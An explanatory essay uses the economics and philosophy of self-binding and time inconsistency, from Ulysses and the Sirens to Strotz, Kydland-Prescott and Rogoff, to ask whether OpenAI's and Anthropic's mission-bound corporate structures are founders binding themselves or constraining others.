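# Self-binding and time inconsistency as reasons for mission-bound AI company structures

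## Self-binding and the AI companies it is said to explain

Self-binding means limiting one's later choices now because one expects to choose badly later. People do this with money, alcohol and medical treatment, and some political theorists see a constitution as a nation binding itself. Two of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have given a nonprofit or a trust legal power over their businesses. One explanation is self-binding. On this account, the founders expected money and competition to tempt them to neglect safety, so they limited their later choices while they still wanted to protect it.

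### Ulysses and the Sirens

The standard illustration of self-binding comes from Book XII of Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses (the Latin name for Odysseus) is sailing home from Troy, and his route passes the island of the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. The sorceress Circe tells him how to hear the song and survive. On her advice, he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has the men tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he hears the song, he signals to the men to free him, as Circe predicted. Two of them add more rope, and the others row on until the island is out of earshot.

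Every later case of self-binding needs the same four parts: a foreseen temptation, a decision made beforehand, a rope, and a crew that disobeys.

Ulysses knew from Circe what would tempt him and where, and that the effect would wear off once the ship had passed. Few people who bind themselves know that much. If they guess wrong about the danger, their commitment may prevent them from responding to the real one.

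Ulysses also decided early, while he could still think about the song without wanting it. That timing is the main reason to side with the earlier Ulysses over the later one. Both are sure of what they want, but the earlier one could weigh the song against the rest of his life.

Ulysses needed the rope because a resolution would have failed. It had to hold when he pulled hard against it and come off afterwards.

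Ulysses was the captain, so the rope would have been useless if his crew obeyed an order to untie him. He had to give an order that cancelled his own later orders, and the men had to accept that he had no authority over the knots for the next hour or so. They also needed wax in their ears, because without it they would have wanted to steer for the island as badly as he did, and nobody on board would have been fit to refuse him.

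Doctors and lawyers use the term "Ulysses contract" for an arrangement that lets others hold a person to an earlier decision against that person's later wishes. For example, a patient who is well might sign instructions for treatment during a future illness. Even in such cases, people disagree about whether the earlier decision should override the later wishes.

### Terms for the parts

For example, a woman might decide in January to save $200 a month for a course that starts in December. She knows from experience that on each payday she will prefer to spend that month's $200 and start saving the next month. Her plan suffers from *time inconsistency* because it is the best plan when she makes it, but she will want to abandon it later even if nothing unexpected happens. If her boiler breaks in May and she spends the savings on a new one, that isn't time inconsistency but a sensible response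 to news, which she would have approved of in January. Economists have built formal models of time inconsistency since the 1950s.

Suppose she puts the money in an account that takes a tenth of anything she withdraws before December. The account is a *commitment device*, something that prevents or penalizes a later change of course. This one only penalizes it. If she has saved $1,000, she can still take out $900 at any time, and she may sometimes think that's worth losing $100.

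She could instead arrange for her sister to countersign every withdrawal. This is *delegation*, which means handing a decision to someone whose aims or incentives differ from one's own later ones. The two sisters want the same thing in January, but the arrangement helps only if they want different things on payday, so a sister who hopes to share a holiday paid for out of the account is a poor choice. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda on how people and machines might cooperate better, lists delegation as a commitment device alongside reputation, contracts and hardware.

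In a company, self-binding can rely on a *guardian*, a person or body with the power to hold the company to its mission, such as a nonprofit's board or the trustees of a trust. A guardian can do more than a penalty such as a bank's withdrawal fee, because it can look at the circumstances and distinguish a real need, like a broken boiler, from a moment of weakness. Unlike the fee, however, a guardian can be persuaded to give way.

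### Corporate forms that give a mission legal force

In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) explains that when safety and profit conflict, the prevailing norm in Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, is that shareholder returns should come first. Courts leave managers considerable room to consider social risks, but law and business custom together push them towards profit. A *mission-bound structure* is a corporate form that gives legal force to a stated public purpose, or gives its guardians legal power over the business. It can change what the directors must aim at or who chooses them. Changing who chooses them is generally the stronger measure, since directors tend to listen to the people who can remove them.

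*Nonprofit control* changes who makes the decisions. A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not pay out its surplus to private individuals, and its board usually picks its own successors. This frees the board from investors, but it also leaves the organisation with no shares to sell, which is a serious handicap in a business as expensive as AI. A nonprofit can get around this by setting up a for-profit company that investors buy into, while its own board keeps the final say. The arrangement is rare in the United States, where tax rules discourage it, but McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that foundations own businesses quite often in Denmark.

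A *capped-profit* company limits how much its investors can make. OpenAI (2019) introduced the term for a new subsidiary whose first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. A cap reduces the temptation itself, because an investor who has reached it gains nothing from further profit. Until then, investors have the usual incentive to seek profit, and a cap of 100 times their investment lets them make a lot before they reach it.

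A *public benefit corporation* (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, its directors must weigh the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the purpose in its charter, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The PBC form changes what directors aim at but does not by itself change who elects them, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein think it weak for that reason. It relies on statements of purpose, legal duties and disclosure, which do little to stop a company that treats the public purpose as a pretext.

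In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for the benefit of particular people, who can complain to a court if the trustees do it badly. A *purpose trust* is a much newer variation in which the trustees manage the property to achieve a purpose. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by outside lawyers who advised Anthropic on the trust, describes it as a purpose trust. Its property is a special class of Anthropic stock, which is valuable to the trustees' purpose because of the votes attached to it.

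Shares normally carry votes and a claim on profits in fixed proportion, so whoever invests the most money has the most say. A *special voting share* separates the two. It may let its holder elect certain directors or cast a set fraction of all votes, without entitling the holder to any money. Lawyers can use such shares to give a guardian power over the founders or to give the founders power over everyone else. Anthropic has issued stock for both purposes.

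### The two companies in outline

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015. Its announcement (OpenAI, 2015) said it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and reported $1 billion in pledges from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other donors. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a capped-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise the billions of dollars it expected to need for computing and staff. On 28 October 2025 the board's chair announced a further reorganisation in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. When the reorganisation closed, the Foundation held 26% of the Group's equity, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and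 employees, former employees and other investors held the rest. All of them now own ordinary stock, with no cap on returns. In June 2026 *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that the company had filed confidentially for a listing but had not decided on the timing.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation founded in 2021. Martin Cid Magazine names the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, both former OpenAI employees, as its founders; there were also five other co-founders. In 2023 the company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as a body of five trustees, with arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. Morley and colleagues describe a schedule under which the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two,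 then three. By November 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering priced at $83 a share. Anthropic (2026) put the gross proceeds at about $93.5 billion, with another $26 billion or so from a private sale to business partners such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

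### Ropes and crews in a company

The story of Ulysses is easy to map onto these two histories. The temptation is the money and *race pressure*, the incentive to relax safeguards because rivals may get ahead. The decision made beforehand is the charter or trust agreement, which the founders adopted when the sums were smaller. The rope is the set of legal powers that the document creates, and the crew is the guardian.

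Some of what the founders and their observers have written fits this reading. In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the company would merge with a like-minded organisation, even at the cost of its investors' returns, to avoid a race that would make it hard to put safety first. They also wrote that only board members without a financial stake could vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, which shields those voters from the financial temptation. McDonnell and Rozenshtein hold that both companies chose their unusual forms on the theory that an exclusive focus on profit leads AI developers into unsafe choices. This is good evidence that the founders foresaw a temptation, but weaker evidence that they expected to feel it themselves. A founder who completely trusts his own judgement might build the same structure to constrain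 investors or a successor.

The comparison also has limits. Ulysses faced one brief temptation, whereas a company that succeeds meets larger offers every year. His crew did not depend on him for their positions while he was bound, but the people who enforce a company's restraints may owe their appointments to its leaders. He also could not untie himself, while the people who run a company can often amend the documents that restrain them if enough of the right parties agree.

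The first question about OpenAI and Anthropic is whether their founders adopted these structures to bind themselves. Founders may also adopt such a structure to reassure employees, customers, investors or governments, a different motive that can coexist with self-binding. The second question is whether the structures would hold. That depends on the answer to a question Stokel-Walker asked on the day Anthropic's shares began to trade, "who actually gets to say no?" when commercial interests and the mission collide.

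## Why a sincere founder might expect to break a promise

Suppose the founder of an AI company sincerely promises to hold back every new model until it has passed its safety tests. She may still doubt that she will keep her word, for any of four reasons. A delay that seemed acceptable in advance may seem too great a sacrifice when the time comes (present bias). The staff and donors she wanted to attract with the promise may already have joined and donated (strategic inconsistency). She may no longer care as much about safety (changed values). Or a competitor may be about to overtake her (race pressure). A remedy for one of these problems can be useless against another, so it matters which one a company's structure is meant to address.

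### Present bias

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, gave the first formal account of the problem, under an epigraph from the *Odyssey*. He imagined a person who chooses the best plan for consuming a fixed stock of something over time and may revise the plan whenever he likes. Even if everything turned out as he expected, he usually would not keep to the plan, because of how people discount the future.

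A man might look forward to drinking champagne next 26 September because it is his birthday, or care little about it because September is months away. The birthday matters as much to him in January as in August, but his interest in the champagne grows as the date gets closer. He can still keep to his plans if each further year of delay reduces the weight he gives an event by the same proportion. The weight of 1958 relative to 1957 is then the same in 1956 as in 1957, so he divides his money between the two years the same way at either date. Strotz showed that under any other pattern of discounting by distance, people will want to revise their plans. He suspected that most people are born with a pattern that gives extra weight to whatever is close.

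Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, captured that extra weight with a single number. At date t, a person values present and future consumption as

u(cₜ) + β[δu(cₜ₊₁) + δ²u(cₜ₊₂) + …]

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming c. The factor δ, usually a little below 1, represents ordinary patience and reduces value evenly with each period. The factor β, also between 0 and 1, marks down everything that isn't happening now. In a later lecture, Laibson (2010), in *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, offered his audience a 15-minute massage now or a 20-minute one in an hour, and then the same choice a week later. Someone with a low β may take the short massage today and the long one next week, although an extra hour's wait buys the same five minutes in both cases.

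Now take a founder with β = 0.5, and set δ to 1 to keep the sums simple. (Laibson drew his own illustration with β at 0.6, so 0.5 is not outlandish.) Skipping the safety delay will gain her 6 at once, in whatever units she uses to measure what she cares about, and cost her 10 later. A year ahead, the gain and the cost both lie in the future, so she halves both:

0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2

She wants the delay. On the day, the gain is immediate and she halves only the cost:

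6 − 0.5 × 10 = +1

She skips the delay. She has learned nothing in the meantime, and the harm is as large as she always thought it would be.

A founder who foresees this should be willing to give up as much as 2 in advance for a reliable restraint. Skipping is worth only 1 to her on the day, so an immediate penalty of slightly more than 1 would deter her. A later penalty would have to exceed 2, because she would discount it by half too.

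If no restraint is available, she can use what Strotz called consistent planning and choose the best plan among those she will actually follow. She might promise a delay of two weeks instead of three months, or decide not to build the model at all. People who don't notice the problem, whom Strotz called spendthrifts, keep making plans and dropping them.

There is some evidence that people pay to restrain themselves. Strotz took his salary over twelve months when he could have had it over nine, and gave up the interest. According to Laibson, American households held domestic assets of $28.5 trillion at the end of 1994, over two-thirds of them in forms that are hard to turn into cash quickly, such as pensions and houses. That is weak evidence by itself, since people also buy houses to live in. Strotz wondered why people don't bind themselves more often. He thought it was because they don't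 know what they will want or what chances will come up, so they also give things up to keep their options open. For the same reason, some designers of commitments add an escape clause, which lets someone override the commitment in return for a set penalty.

Laibson also explains why a simple contract may not be enough. Suppose a woman asks a friend to fine her if she fails to save. The two can later agree to drop the fine. If the friend insists on it, American courts will generally refuse to enforce it, because they award compensation for losses and the friend has lost nothing. A founder would need someone with their own reason to hold her to the bargain.

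It is uncertain how far this applies to a company. Strotz wrote that his decision-maker could be a firm, but the experiments Laibson relies on tested animals and individual people. Boards may deliberate for weeks, and some members may be more patient than the founder. Still, the timing in AI fits the pattern well. A launch can bring in money this quarter, while the harm from a badly tested model may take years to appear.

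### Promises that other people act on

A founder might believe that she is free of present bias, but *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even a planner without this flaw can have good reason to break a promise. In one of its examples, the best outcome is that nobody builds on a flood plain and the government spends nothing on dams, so officials announce that they will never protect houses there. If people believed this, they would stay away. But once the houses are there, protecting them is better for everyone than letting them flood, and officials who care about the residents will build the dams. People can foresee this, so they build the houses.

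Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone may copy it, but a government that cancelled patents for that reason would soon have fewer new inventions.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), published when the two economists won the Nobel prize, describes the general form of time inconsistency using two periods. In the first, people act on the policy they expect, and in the second, the government chooses the policy. By then people have already acted, so the government ignores the effect of its policy on their earlier decisions and generally chooses a different policy from the one it would have committed to at the start. This happens even though the government and its citizens want the same thing throughout and nothing unforeseen occurs.

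The best-known application is to inflation. Kydland and Prescott sketched it, and *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) analyzes what happens when the situation repeats. The version below uses squared terms, as do the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Time Inconsistency and the Inflation Bias* (2014).

A central banker chooses the inflation rate, π. Employers and workers have already agreed on wages in the light of the inflation they expect, πᵉ. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour turns out to be cheap, firms hire more people, and output y rises above its normal level ȳ:

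y = ȳ + b(π − πᵉ)

The banker dislikes inflation. He would also like output to exceed its normal level by an amount k, because taxes and other distortions discourage work. He therefore tries to minimise the loss

L = ½π² + ½λ(y − ȳ − k)²

where λ is the weight he gives to output. Putting the first equation into the second gives

L = ½π² + ½λ[b(π − πᵉ) − k]²

Suppose he has discretion, meaning that he may choose π after the wage bargain. He then has to take πᵉ as it stands, and the loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to π is zero:

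π + λb[b(π − πᵉ) − k] = 0

The public understands his reasoning and predicts his choice correctly, so πᵉ = π. The term b(π − πᵉ) disappears, which leaves

π = λbk

Output is y = ȳ, the same as it would have been with no inflation. If a rule binds the banker beforehand, people expect the inflation rate the rule sets. Output is then ȳ whatever that rate is, so the best rule is π = 0.

With b = λ = 1 and k = 2, discretion produces inflation of 2 and a loss of 4, while the rule produces a loss of 2. But if everybody trusts the rule and expects zero inflation, the banker can cut the loss to 1 by surprising them with inflation of 1. Merely announcing the rule therefore fails, because everyone knows he would break it with the best intentions, and they all end up with the loss of 4.

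Barro and Gordon asked whether the fear of losing a reputation could replace a binding rule. In their model, a central banker who breaks his word gains for one period and then faces a period in which the public expects high inflation. If the rule was zero inflation, the loss is the same size as the gain but counts for less because it comes later, so reputation alone cannot sustain that rule. It can sustain a rate between zero and the discretionary rate, and the more patient the banker is, the closer that rate is to zero. Anything that makes surprise inflation more valuable, such as a war, pushes the rate up.

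In an AI company, several groups could be in the public's position. Researchers may turn down better-paid jobs because the founder promises to put safety first. Donors may give to a nonprofit because it promises not to chase profits. Legislators may hold off on regulation because the company promises to restrain itself, and rivals may slow down because it promises not to take advantage. Once they have acted, the promise has already had its effect. A founder who cares as much as ever about the mission might then sincerely conclude that releasing a model early would pay for more safety research. A shrewd researcher can predict this while she is still trying to recruit him, and take the other job even though she has never broken a promise.

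The flood plain analogy fits donors best, because a company cannot return money it has already spent, much as a homeowner cannot easily unbuild a house. Staff are in a stronger position because a company has to recruit every year, and a founder who breaks a promise to this year's researchers may struggle to hire next year's. A rival that slowed down can also speed up again.

Two other differences matter more. First, the banker in the model wants what the public wants, whereas a founder who breaks a promise to donors to get rich does not. She has an ordinary conflict of interest, which can be explained without Kydland and Prescott. Second, statisticians publish the inflation rate, but outsiders can rarely tell how thoroughly a company tested an AI model, so a founder may be able to break her promise without anyone adjusting their expectations.

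Where the analogy does hold, the founder needs a rule that the others can see and that already binds her when they make their decisions. Willpower wouldn't help, because her problem isn't weakness. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences traces the central bank reforms that began in the early 1990s to this research. One remedy economists have proposed is to delegate monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does.

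### Changed values

The present-biased founder and the central banker keep the same aims throughout, but Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, described a man who fears that his will change. A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse consent if he ever asks for it. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and of the man who is asking as "his corrupted later self". In middle age he does ask for her consent, which raises the question of whether she is free to give it.

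Parfit points out that this case differs from that of Ulysses, whose judgement the Sirens had clouded, because the middle-aged landowner is calm and in his right mind. Most people think that a man in that state can always release someone from a promise made to him, whatever he said when he asked for it. Parfit compares him to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later contrary order. If the general then tells them to forget those instructions and retreat, they should retreat.

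On this view the wife's promise no longer binds her, unless she made it to somebody other than her husband as he is now. Parfit thinks she can reasonably believe that she did. He held that a person's identity over time consists largely in links of memory, character and intention, and that these links can weaken so much that it makes sense to speak of an earlier and a later self. She made her promise to the young man she married, and in the sense that matters to her he is gone. Nobody can release her from it, just as nobody could release her from a promise she had made to a friend, now dead, to help his children.

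In an earlier version of the story, Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, called it plausible that a person can bind only his present self. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replied that if this is true, the young man had no right to sign away land that a later self would inherit. If the young man and the later self are the same person, he can release his wife from her promise. Beck added that the wife will also have changed after some twenty years, so on Parfit's own principles her old promise may no longer bind her.

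Beck's objection is strong against the idea that the earlier self has moral authority simply because he values his ideals so highly. It is weaker against the arrangement itself, because the law treats the young and the middle-aged man as one person, and the document takes effect whatever philosophers conclude about his identity. But his legal power to bind his later self doesn't show that he should use it.

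Strotz had raised the same question about a man who sets up an irrevocable trust and later tries to revoke it, asking at which date his wishes should count. His tentative answer was to trust a person's judgement about how to divide his money over the rest of his life, starting a couple of years from now, because temptations that far off have little effect on him. This favours the earlier self in a case of present bias, but it doesn't settle a case of changed values like the landowner's. He may have grown selfish, or he may have learned from other estates that peasants who receive land without seed or tools soon lose it. For Ulysses, the matter was settled once the ship had passed the island, but the landowner may resent his document for the rest of his life, whether he was right or wrong to sign it.

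An AI founder who comes to think that people exaggerated the dangers is in a similar position. Either the evidence or the money may have changed her mind, and she can't easily tell which. That is a reason to give someone else a say, but not to assume that she was right the first time. The other person should share her original aims and be unlikely to change in the same way, which rules out a colleague with the same stock options.

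### Race pressure

A competitor can give a founder reason to break a promise even if she is patient and her values stay the same. Suppose a founder has no present bias (β = 1). Skipping the delay has a benefit of 6 and a harm of 10, for a net value of −4, so she waits. Then a competitor announces a model for next month. Waiting would now lose her customers and researchers, so the benefit of skipping rises to 12. Alternatively, she may reason that the competitor will release something dangerous anyway, so her restraint prevents less harm and the harm from skipping falls to 4. In either case, the net value of skipping is now +2.

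This is not time inconsistency in Strotz's strict sense, which requires that a person abandon a plan even though everything he expected has come true. If the competitor took the founder by surprise, she is like the woman who spent her savings on a broken boiler. Asked a year earlier what to do about such a rival, she would have given the same answer, and a commitment to delay regardless would force her to do something she thought wrong at both dates. If she foresaw the rival, she could have written the exception into her plan.

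This is a case of time inconsistency only if the founder foresaw the pressure and wanted in advance to resist it. But if her values stay the same, she needs a reason to want to resist something she will later think worth doing, and the race alone is not such a reason.

The founder may expect to be present-biased. Suppose β is again 0.5 and the later loss is still 10, but competition raises the immediate gain from 6 to 9. On the day, skipping the delay is now worth 9 − 5 = +4 to her, up from +1, so an immediate penalty has to be about four times as large to stop her. In advance, she values skipping at 0.5 × (9 − 10) = −0.5, so she would give up at most 0.5 for a restraint that used to be worth 2 to her. Competition of this kind means that she needs a stronger restraint but is less willing to give something up for it. Once the gain exceeds 10, she prefers to skip the delay both in advance and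 on the day.

A founder may also want to restrain herself because her rivals are watching. If a competitor cuts corners only because he expects her to, a visible restraint on her could slow them both down. This is another case of strategic inconsistency, with the competitor in the role of the public. The restraint works only if he would prefer to go slowly, since a competitor who simply wants to win would welcome it. She would therefore do better with a conditional commitment that holds as long as the others keep theirs. Even shared commitments can be fragile. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of governments, which come under great pressure in a pandemic to renege on agreements to share supplies.

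Finally, rivalry may make her overestimate how close the competitor is. An outsider's assessment of the competitor might then help more than a fixed rule. But a founder who mentions only the race has given a reason for agreements between companies or for regulation, not yet for binding herself.

| Source of the broken promise | What changes before the day comes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias | The gain from breaking the promise becomes immediate | A lock, or a penalty large enough to outweigh the temptation |
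| Strategic inconsistency | Other people have already acted on the promise | A visible rule that binds the founder before they act, or delegation |
| Changed values | The founder's aims | A requirement for consent from someone who still holds the original aims |
| Race pressure | What rivals do | A conditional commitment, ideally one that rivals share; freedom to revise the plan if the pressure is real news |

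## Do the founders bind themselves or other people?

A founder who gives a trust power over her company's board may be guarding against what she herself will want in five years, or against other people, such as her investors, a future buyer, the next chief executive or a co-founder. The legal documents could be identical in both cases. If she distrusts only the others, the structure is an ordinary use of power to limit what they can do later, not self-binding.

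### Whose temptation the founders named

OpenAI made the plainest admission that it was binding itself. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a strategy statement from February 2023, it said it had capped its shareholders' returns "so that we aren't incentivized to attempt to capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. By writing "we", OpenAI described the danger as something the company itself might do for money, not only as pressure from its investors.

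In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI had already promised to minimise conflicts of interest "among our employees and stakeholders" while it gathered the large resources it expected to need. Those employees included founders who worked there. OpenAI also promised that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. There is little point in making such a promise unless one expects to want to keep racing. But OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and named no outsider who could invoke the clause, so the promise depended on OpenAI's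 own resolve.

The 2019 rules had more force. OpenAI applied the profit cap to employees as well as investors, and allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake at any one time. Three of the eight directors were employees: Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman. Brockman and Sutskever signed the announcement, so they were publishing a rule that would take away their own votes on conflicted decisions if they took a stake. Every investor and employee also signed paperwork accepting that the duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. But OpenAI warned in the same announcement that it might "update our implementation as the world changes".

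In a 2023 interview, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Altman why people should trust him, and he replied that they shouldn't. "No one person should be trusted here," he said, in Fast Company Middle East's version of the quote. He added that he had no super-voting shares and that the board could fire him, which he thought was important. According to Analytics India Magazine, he also believed the board should become more democratic over time, until it included all of humanity.

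Altman's remark that the board could fire him expresses distrust of a person with power, himself included, and has little to do with money. He owned no equity in OpenAI and said he already had enough money. He wanted the job for the impact, an interesting life and access to the conversation. A board that can dismiss him can take away those rewards, while a profit cap does not affect them. The board did dismiss him in November 2023, though he was back within days. Fortune (2024) reported that at Davos two months later he recalled his remark and added, "The board did that."

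Anthropic's founders have told the public much less about their own weaknesses. Most of what Anthropic wrote about its trust in 2023 concerns the pressure on directors from stockholders, who can remove or sue them. Its other reason for the trust was externalities, the costs and benefits of a deal that fall on people outside it. A customer can bargain with Anthropic over the price of its models, but the public cannot charge it for creating a risk to national security.

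In that account, Anthropic also wrote that the trust can ensure that the "organizational leadership" has an incentive to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks, instead of putting first place in the market above everything else. This comes closer to the founders binding themselves, because they were the leadership.

Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, was more ambiguous in a 2024 interview with Time. He said there is a clear economic advantage to having the best model on the market for longer, but extra weeks of testing make the safety researchers more confident about a launch. He said it had been very important "that we not be railroaded" into releasing a model they weren't sure was safe. The word "railroaded" usually implies pressure from someone else. In the same article, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, talked about externalities again. He thought markets handle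 many things very well but do not deal with the danger that AI models will act autonomously or disrupt the economy in new ways.

Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who designed the trust with Anthropic, used the language of self-binding without saying whose commitment might weaken. They wrote that Anthropic wanted a legal architecture that "could commit the company to safety and responsibility" while still making profits for investors. They traced the trust to the founders' deep commitment to social good, and nothing in their account suggests that the founders might one day need protection from themselves.

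I would be a mistake to read too much into any of this.

Lawyers are unlikely to publish a statement that their clients might be corrupted, so their silence on this is weak evidence. A chief executive can also gain from telling people not to trust him, because it makes a good impression on those whose trust he needs.

Still, both companies' later statements place the danger further from the founders. In a letter to California's attorney general defending its reorganisation, OpenAI (2025) said that its founders had chosen a charity as the "most effective vehicle" for the mission, and attributed the focus on private gain to its for-profit competitors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, quotes Anthropic's prospectus as calling the seven co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". People can believe that about themselves and still want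 a check on their power, but people who mainly feared their own future decisions wouldn't describe themselves this way.

### Handing the decision to someone with different aims

The case for self-binding also rests on a theory from central banking about why sensible people would give power to somebody who disagrees with them, so it doesn't depend on confessions.

The central banker in the earlier example produces inflation that nobody wants. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) proposed that society appoint someone who dislikes inflation more than society does. This banker has full discretion but is less tempted to create surprise inflation. The public therefore expects less inflation, and actual inflation is lower too.

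The drawback appears when something unexpected happens to the economy. Suppose that a shock e hits output after employers and workers have agreed on wages, and that the banker sees it before he chooses inflation:

y = ȳ + b(π − πᵉ) + e

Society gives output the weight λ, and the banker it appoints gives output a smaller weight, λ′. With b = 1, he minimises

½π² + ½λ′(π − πᵉ + e − k)²

The public can predict his average behaviour but not the shock, so πᵉ = λ′k, and he chooses

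π = λ′k − [λ′/(1 + λ′)]e

A smaller λ′ reduces average inflation, λ′k, but also his response to the shock. When output falls, he allows less extra inflation to support it, and output ends up e/(1 + λ′) away from normal.

This example keeps λ = 1 and k = 2, and the shock is +4 or −4 with equal probability. The losses below use society's weight on output, whoever the banker is.

| Banker | λ′ | Average inflation | Movement in output after a shock of 4 | Society's average loss |
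|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares society's aims | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Dislikes inflation more | ½ | 1 | 2.7 | 6.9 |
| Cares only about inflation | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 10.0 |

With shocks this large, appointing a zealot is worse than no remedy. If the shocks were half as large, the zealot would produce a loss of 4.0, compared with 5.0 for the banker who shares society's aims, but the moderate would do better than both, with a loss of 3.6. Rogoff's general result is that the best appointee cares more about inflation than society does but still cares about output.

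A trustee without equity resembles Rogoff's banker. A founder whose fortune is in company stock may give an early launch more weight than she thinks it deserves. A trustee who gains nothing from the launch doesn't have that problem, even if he is no wiser or kinder than she is. Anthropic pays its trustees only for their time and service. One of them, Ben Bernanke, was a central banker himself and led the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014. Anthropic announced on 9 July 2026 that he had joined the trust, according to Reuters.

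Rogoff's banker reacts to shocks less than the public would like, and this drawback also applies to an AI company's trustees. For an AI company, a shock might be a rival's release, a sudden shortage of cash or the discovery that a model already on sale is dangerous. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, distinguishes between managers who put other things ahead of safety, which he calls a conflict problem, and managers who fail to recognise a danger, which he calls a competence problem. Outsiders with no stake are less conflicted, but they know less than insiders, especially directors who founded the company. A trustee may therefore not see a shock until somebody tells him, whereas Rogoff's banker sees it perfectly.

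Anthropic's design lessens this drawback. The trustees must balance stockholders' interests against the public's, so their job is closer to the moderate's than the zealot's. They choose directors and let those directors run the company. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it didn't expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

The same design also weakens the remedy. Rogoff's central banker sets the inflation rate himself, but a trustee who is indifferent to the share price can affect a launch only by way of the directors, who must then influence the executives. Time pointed out that the directors the trust elects also owe duties to stockholders, and so face much the same incentives as the rest of the board.

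Rogoff's remedy also requires society to leave the banker alone when he refuses to stimulate the economy. If the government could replace him as soon as he refused, the public would go back to expecting the old rate of inflation.

### Giving up part of the reward

A founder can also keep control of a decision but reduce what she would gain from making it badly. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, asked why anyone would start an organisation whose legal form stops them from taking the profits. Their answer begins with customers who must pay before they can judge what they are buying.

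Suppose parents pay a nursery in advance. They would pay $100 for good care, which costs the owner $60 to provide, and $60 for poor care, which costs her $40. She dislikes giving poor care about as much as losing $15. If she can keep the profits, giving poor care saves her $20, so she does it. The parents foresee this and pay only $60. She makes $20, but her dislike of giving poor care offsets $15 of that, so she is $5 better off overall.

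In a nonprofit, she can enjoy a surplus only indirectly, perhaps through a nicer office, and each dollar is worth 50 cents to her. Cutting corners would gain her the equivalent of $10, which isn't worth the $15 of discomfort. The parents can work this out too, so they pay $100. The surplus is $40, worth $20 to her, and she is better off because she made profit less attractive to herself.

Glaeser and Shleifer showed that even a completely self-interested entrepreneur may choose the nonprofit form for this reason. The form also protects donors, volunteers and employees, who might otherwise worry that the owner will pocket what they contribute. OpenAI's start as a nonprofit in 2015, when it needed both donations and researchers, fits their account well. The nursery owner reassures the parents by giving up money that she would later want, so evidence that founders wanted to reassure other people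 doesn't count against self-binding.

OpenAI's profit cap worked in a similar way but left far more of the reward in place. Weiss doubts that caps have much effect. A large technology company may invest in an AI developer to get early access to its technology, and a cap on returns doesn't limit that benefit. He also argues that capped investors have less reason to take financial risks, and may therefore oppose a strategy that gives up money now for safer technology that might pay off later.

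*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI firms commit in advance to donating a large part of any profits so enormous that only an economically transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. Committing early is much cheaper. For a firm with a one-in-a-thousand chance of making $1 trillion, promising away half costs $500 million in expectation, compared with $500 billion once it has the money. Before the breakthrough, no firm knows whether it will have to pay, so rivals may all be willing to sign.

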